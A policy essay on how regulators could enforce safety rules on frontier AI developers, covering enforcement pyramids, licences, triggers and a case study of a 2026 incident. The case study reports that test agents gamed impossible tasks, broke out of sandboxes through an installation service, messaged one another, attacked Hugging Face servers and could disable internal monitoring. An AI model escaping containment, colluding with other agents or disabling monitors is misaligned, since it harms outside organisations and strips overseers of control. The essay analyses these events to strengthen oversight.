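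Google made a more serious threat in Australia in January 2021, when it told a parliamentary committee that it would withdraw its search engine if a proposed law forced it to pay news publishers on the terms then planned. Google handled about 95 per cent of Australian searches. Microsoft then announced that it would accept the law and invest in its own search engine, Bing. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, who had spoken to Microsoft's chief executive, said the company was confident. Google stayed and began signing deals with publishers. The government also softened the law before passing it, so the threat partly worked, and nobody outside Google knows how much Microsoft's offer mattered. But Morrison could hardly have resisted the threat so comfortably if there had been no other search engine.

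A hospital that can change models in ten days is protected whether the regulator removes the developer or the developer withdraws. Withdrawal is harder to manage because the developer chooses the timing and has no reason to help. A regulator should therefore require several months' notice as a condition of the licence and hold a deposit that the developer forfeits if it leaves early. It should also keep the escrow copy and the reserved chips within its own jurisdiction. Small countries could share these arrangements with their neighbours, since a developer that could easily leave one small country would be more reluctant to leave a group of ten.

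### Making owners and managers pay

Guaranteeing that service will continue could make developers reckless. If hospitals never lose their service, they have little reason to avoid a developer with a poor safety record, and the developer has less to fear from being caught. Deposit insurance has a similar effect on banks, because people with insured savings don't need to ask what their bank does with the money.

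Hospitals are poor judges of a frontier model's safety, so the public loses little if they stop trying to assess it. Customers should still face some consequence for being unprepared, so a regulator could give priority for reserved capacity to those that have completed their drills.

The developer's incentives depend on what happens to its owners and managers. The Credit Suisse plan would have protected customers while wiping out shareholders and replacing the management. In the takeover that happened instead, shareholders received 3 billion francs, less than half the bank's market value two days earlier. Individual managers were harder to hold responsible, and FINMA (2023) later asked for a senior managers regime, which assigns each area of responsibility to a named executive. Planning for continuity also can't make up for weak enforcement beforehand. Global Relay's *How recent bank failures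 provide lessons for crisis management* quotes Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, as saying that resolution planning "cannot replace supervision".

The comparison with banks does not hold for ownership. Shares in a failed bank are worth little, so a government can cancel them without taking much from shareholders. But a developer that has hidden its test results may be solvent and worth $100 billion. Its shareholders would sue if the state took the company without payment, and in many countries they would probably win.

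A licence could deal with this by setting the terms before anyone invests. After a finding of serious breach, the administrator would take control, dividends would stop, and executives would lose their unpaid bonuses and shares. Any profit from serving critical users would go towards the cost of moving them, much as Wells Fargo had to give up the profits on its pandemic loans. If the administrator then sold the business, the owners would receive only what remained after fines, compensation and the regulator's costs. They would probably lose less than if the licence were revoked outright, but they would have much more reason to believe the penalty would be imposed.

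## Deciding when to escalate, when to ease off, and who decides

Once hospitals and banks have a fallback, a regulator can use harsher sanctions, but it still has to decide when. Ayres and Braithwaite would start with persuasion and move up one step each time the last one fails. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, explain why that rule doesn't suit every risk or every firm. These British legal scholars had studied how their country's environment department enforced its rules on matters such as fishing, pesticides and cattle records.

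### Where climbing step by step fails

If a breach could cause a catastrophe, a regulator that begins with a warning letter may never get the chance to escalate. Baldwin and Black therefore think some risks call for the higher steps of the pyramid immediately. They also point out that firms often respond less to regulators than to competitors or the habits of their industry, and climbing the pyramid step by step against such a firm wastes time and money.

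The regulator can deal with catastrophic risks by entering the pyramid high. This is compatible with Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, since they only presume in favour of the lower steps. It has a cost, because firms that think a regulator is fair are more willing to comply, and starting with persuasion helps to show fairness. A regulator can limit that cost by publishing in advance the breaches that lead straight to a high step. For frontier AI, four seem serious enough:

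- hiding or falsifying the results of safety tests;
- defying an order to stop, or training a model without permission;
- publishing a model's weights against an order, or leaving them badly protected against theft;
- continuing to run a model after staff learn that it has escaped from its test environment or attacked outside computers.

All four can cause irreversible harm or deprive the regulator of the evidence it needs to use the lower steps. Late reports, disputed thresholds and a first technical failure that the developer reports promptly should not be on the list.

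Starting with a severe measure rarely has to mean revoking a licence. The regulator should first order whatever ends the danger, usually a partial stop, and decide on punishment later. A mine inspector can clear a tunnel without proving that anybody broke a rule, and an AI regulator should be able to halt a dangerous test before it knows who was at fault.

Firms that don't respond to sanctions are a harder problem. Braithwaite later proposed negotiating with well-meaning firms, deterring calculating ones, and incapacitating those that are incompetent or irrational. Baldwin and Black note that research has questioned whether firms fall into such distinct types. It is probably easier to classify the breach than the firm. If a warning never reached the right manager, a fine will do less good than a correction plan and a supervisor. If the managers read the warning and decided a delay would be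 too expensive, the company needs to lose more than it gained by going ahead.

Where the cause is competition, punishing one developer may not help. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the heads of leading AI companies said publicly in September 2026 that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. A company that loses three months for breaking a rule still faces the same competition afterwards. The regulator should therefore tighten the rule for every developer, using Ayres and Braithwaite's second pyramid, which applies to whole industries.

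### Seriousness first, cooperation second

Baldwin and Black also report an objection from the legal scholar Karen Yeung. If a regulator considers only how cooperative a firm is, one that does widespread harm and apologises may get a light penalty, while one that disputes a trivial breach moves towards the harshest sanctions.

The regulator can avoid this by using the seriousness of the breach to set a range of steps, and the developer's cooperation to choose a step within that range. On the nine-step sequence proposed earlier, a late report might never lead beyond step 3, the fines, however stubborn the company is. Concealing a failed safety test might start at step 5, the bar on new releases, and keep supervisors in the company for at least a year, even if the managers show remorse.

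Punishment can also backfire when the people it targets reject the law. Gezelius, drawing partly on ethnographic studies, proposes that tit-for-tat works only if those people think the rule is right, accept the legislator's authority, and agree with the law about what makes someone guilty. This is a hypothesis rather than a measured effect, but it fits the compliance trap Parker described in Australian cartel enforcement.

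Agreement about guilt may be especially hard to reach in AI. Engineers could think it unjust to punish a company for something its software did that nobody asked for. The law should therefore define the breach as something people did, such as ignoring an alert or restarting a test without checking the repair.

### Automatic triggers and discretion

Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that the pyramid appeals to officials partly because it gives theoretical backing to the professional autonomy they want, although gradual escalation has proved difficult in practice. Baldwin and Black explain that an agency may lack the legal powers, fear the political reaction, or not know how the firm has responded so far. British fisheries officials sometimes sent a written warning only if their evidence would probably have stood up in court. A warning that requires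 as much proof as a prosecution is hardly a lower step, so the standard of proof should rise with the sanction, from reasonable suspicion for an information request to clear proof for revocation.

A legislature can also take some decisions away from officials. American banking law has done this since 1991 through "prompt corrective action", which prescribes what regulators must do as a bank's capital falls. At the lowest capital level, they must normally appoint a receiver within 90 days. The rule makes painful decisions harder to put off, but it works only if the trigger measures the danger. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before it failed in 2023.

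AI regulators have no single number like a capital ratio, but four kinds of event could serve as triggers.

| Trigger | Credibility | Fairness | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed deadline | High, since anyone can check a date | Treats everyone alike, but ignores good reasons for delay | Filing something incomplete on time |
| Repeated breach | High if the law fixes the number | Can penalise the developer that reports most | Merging incidents or contesting each one |
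| Concealment | Low until somebody proves it | Most people will think the penalty deserved | Never writing down the bad result |
| Failed fix | High if outsiders test the fix | Can penalise an honest mistake | Fixing only the case that outsiders will test |

Automatic triggers work best for missed deadlines and failed fixes, because an outsider can establish both quickly. Officials need discretion to decide whether a developer concealed something, because that depends on what people knew, but the consequences can be automatic once officials find that it did.

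Basing escalation on the number of repeated breaches is risky because a developer can keep its count down by not reporting them. Suppose the penalty for an incident is 100, the penalty for hiding one is double that, and the regulator discovers one hidden incident in five. Hiding an incident then costs 40 on average, so a developer that cares only about money will report it only if the penalty for a reported incident is below 40. If resident supervisors raise the chance of discovery to one in two, hiding costs 100 on average and almost any discount is enough. The regulator should therefore give large discounts for prompt reports until it can inspect well.

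An automatic trigger can also fail if the regulated company can reset it. American nursing homes did this by correcting their violations just before the deadline for termination. A trigger for AI developers should count all breaches from the past two years, including corrected ones. Different staff should record breaches and impose penalties, because staff who do both may avoid recording a breach that would lead to a severe penalty.

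For steps 2 to 6, which leave existing users with their service, a default is probably better than either full automation or full discretion. The sanction would take effect on a fixed day unless a named official signed and published reasons for withholding it. Officials could still make exceptions, but letting the sanction take effect would be easier than withholding it. Steps 7 to 9 could interrupt the service or ruin the company, so they need a deliberate decision each time, though the law can set the regulator a deadline for making it.

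### What the regulator must be able to see

At first, most of the evidence is available only to the developer. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate what the agents had done.

METR has since urged independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder lists questions it thinks outsiders should answer, including which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they tried to deceive people, whether particular training caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could provide the basic facts sooner.

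OpenAI's terms for METR were much narrower than that. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. OpenAI chose the dates they would examine and could redact any non-public information. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned repairs. METR could therefore describe how the agents behaved but not whether managers had mishandled the warnings, which an enforcement agency would need to know before it punished anybody.

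To its credit, METR also disclosed that, while drafting its report and agreeing redactions, it had kept in mind that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. It stands by its conclusions. A regulator with a legal right of entry would not depend on another invitation, but it would need the alerts, the transcripts, the records of who started and stopped each test, and the right to question staff without their managers present.

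It would also need enough people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that the EU unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five employees, so doing this at each of five developers would take about 25 of the 36. Even then they might be too slow, since the main attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday and much of it took only 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

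Supervisors should therefore spend their time checking that the developer's own monitors can stop a test quickly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a new rule for the most severe alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A regulator could make a rule like this a condition of the licence and test it with an unannounced alarm at night.

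Some outside evaluators now work inside the companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given such access to six METR staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

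These assessors could give a regulator much better evidence, but the arrangements are voluntary and the companies kept the power to stop a test. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor to have that power, under conditions set in advance, just as stock exchanges set in advance how far prices must fall before trading halts. They would not consider the power real until someone had used it or tested it under independent observation.

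*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* makes the legal case for continuous state supervision. It argues that supervisors should have wide discretion only where no other kind of regulation would work, the goal is important enough to justify giving officials so much power, and supervision could succeed. It concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions. The argument that supervision is needed is convincing, since written rules quickly become outdated in this industry. Success is less certain, because supervisors would have to compete with developers to hire engineers.

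### Who decides, and how a developer can object

A government could misuse these powers against a company it dislikes. Several commentators suspected this when the Commerce Department used an unpublished order against Anthropic in June 2026.

Different people should therefore control different steps. Resident supervisors might be allowed to halt an internal test for up to 72 hours. The regulator's head of enforcement could impose steps 2 to 6, and its board would decide on steps 7 to 9 with a court's approval. Ministers could ask the board, but only in a public letter, to delay a revocation while they arranged for hospitals to keep their service.

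The regulator should publish its reasons within two days of any stop, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The developer would get a hearing within a week and a ruling within three weeks from an independent panel with technical staff. A short stop would stay in force until the ruling, because American mine operators learned to escape a severe sanction by contesting everything. Any stop longer than 30 days would need the panel's approval before it began. Customers should also have a right to speak at the hearing, since they may know about harms that neither side has mentioned.

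Agencies that buy AI should have no say in safety sanctions. The Pentagon could give the regulator evidence of a dangerous flaw, but the regulator would publish where the evidence came from and test it independently. Contract law would still govern disagreements about contract terms. Before extending a stop beyond a week, the regulator would have to run the same test on competing models. If they failed too, it would have to restrict them as well or explain why it treated them differently.

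Baldwin and Black warn that guidelines of this kind can tie a regulator up in costly procedure and settle important policies with little democratic scrutiny. That is a reason to put the main deadlines in the statute and keep the rest short. The rules would not restrain a government willing to replace the regulator's board with its supporters, but they would make the abuse easier to see and give a court something to enforce.

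### When to step down

Tit-for-tat requires forgiveness, but Baldwin and Black doubt that moving down the pyramid is easy. Harsh sanctions can damage the trust that persuasion depends on. A developer that has just paid a large fine may send its lawyers to every meeting, and the supervisors may expect it to lie.

A regulator should lift an emergency stop as soon as the danger has ended, because the stop is not a punishment. It should lower a sanction for misconduct only when the developer has met three conditions:

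- It has disclosed the full cause of the breach.
- Somebody else has tested the repair.
- The repair has lasted.

The last condition matters because firms relapse, as many American nursing homes did within months. For an AI developer, time alone is not a sufficient test, because its next model may behave differently from the one it repaired. A reasonable minimum might be six months or one further large training run, whichever takes longer.

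The regulator should ease off gradually and withdraw its supervisors last, because they are most likely to notice a relapse. A developer that repeats the breach within two years should return at once to the highest enforcement step it had reached. Otherwise it could comply for a few months, relapse, and receive only a warning letter.

Waiting too long to ease a sanction is also a mistake, because a developer with no prospect of relief has little reason to cooperate. The regulator should review each sanction every three months and publish what the developer still has to do. If the regulator misses a review, the developer could ask the panel to lift the sanction.

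### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet, without some of the safeguards on its public products. An unreleased research model did most of what followed, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

Some of the tasks were impossible, and many agents looked for ways to cheat. They found flaws in a service for installing software and used them to reach the internet and leave one another messages. METR estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack seems mainly to have been an attempt to learn how the test would be scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and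 13 July.

OpenAI had several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of the installation service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had escaped again. The leaders handling the July response did not understand that agents had been communicating. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, six days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network. OpenAI connected the two on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day.

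OpenAI then quarantined the research model and paused some of its training. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, was still on hold in late August. A regulator should credit such steps, but it would have to check them.

Several authorities responded, mostly by asking for information. Lena Park reported for the news site Forkast that fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its evidence. Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. On 11 September a European Commission spokesman said that AI companies should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission then sent OpenAI questions in the autumn.

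On 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. He accuses it of misleading the public and of creating a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Those profits may be hard to prove, because the model being tested was not for sale. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

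That defence has some basis. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained access to outside organisations' systems. But a common problem is a reason to impose the same testing rules on every developer, not an excuse for how one company handled its own warnings.

The right-hand column below is hypothetical. It assumes that a regulator already had the nine-step sequence and that developers had to report any escape from a test environment within 24 hours.

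| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the regulator would have required (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet | A report by 27 May; step 1, with questions and a deadline for closing the route; no similar tests until then |
| 27 June | Staff let the test continue after an alert | A stop the same day; step 2, with a correction plan and resident supervisors |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing | No restart until outsiders had tested the repair and monitors were running; step 3, with daily fines, if OpenAI restarted anyway |
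| 13 July | Hugging Face shut the agents out | Nothing new, unless OpenAI or Hugging Face had identified the agents |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected the attack to its tests and disclosed it | A stop to all tests with reduced safeguards; quarantine of the research model; step 5, barring new releases from the affected training; a hearing by 28 July |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR published their reports | A decision on fines, and on executives if they had hidden or ignored warnings |
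| Early October | OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company could disable monitoring | No step down; limits on those agents until outsiders had tested a fix |
| 16 November | California sued | Continued supervision, with the next review of the sanctions due by January |

Step 4, the loss of the liability shield, would not have helped, because that shield covers harm that customers cause by misusing a model. The bar on releases would have been meant to protect as well as punish. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, so other models from the same training might have learned to do the same.

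The published reports would not have justified steps 7 to 9. Customers were already using GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The regulator would have had to repeat that test before relying on the result. If it held, withdrawing the product would have harmed users and prevented very little.

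The team that saw the escape in May might not have recognised it as reportable, so the duty to report should depend on a plain fact, such as unauthorised internet access, rather than on how serious the event seems. Outside testers might also have missed the flaw that the agents used on 8 July, because it was unknown at the time. Monitoring is more dependable here. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

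No customer depended on the tests, so stopping them would have done the public almost no harm. The obstacle was legal. The Next Web points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents begins when a company puts a model on the market, and the research model was never for sale. A licence that covered training and internal testing would close that gap. It would also give the developer one main regulator to answer to. Baldwin and Black warn that a firm facing several regulators may not know whose demands matter most, and by November OpenAI was hearing from the European Commission and at least 16 American states.

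### Early signs that enforcement is failing

A regulator can usually detect these failures before a disaster reveals them, provided someone outside the enforcement team looks for the signs each year.

| Failure | Early sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Endless negotiation | A second extension of the same deadline | Let the next sanction take effect unless an official publishes reasons against it |
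| Fines treated as a cost | The same breach recurs soon after the developer pays | Bar new releases or freeze growth |
| An untested top sanction | No hospital has practised switching in the past year | Hold a drill and recalculate the disruption cost |
| Paper compliance | Perfect reports while whistleblowers describe problems | Make unannounced tests and question staff alone |
| Political targeting | Unpublished orders, or penalties for one developer when others fail the same test | Test competing models and send the case to the independent panel |
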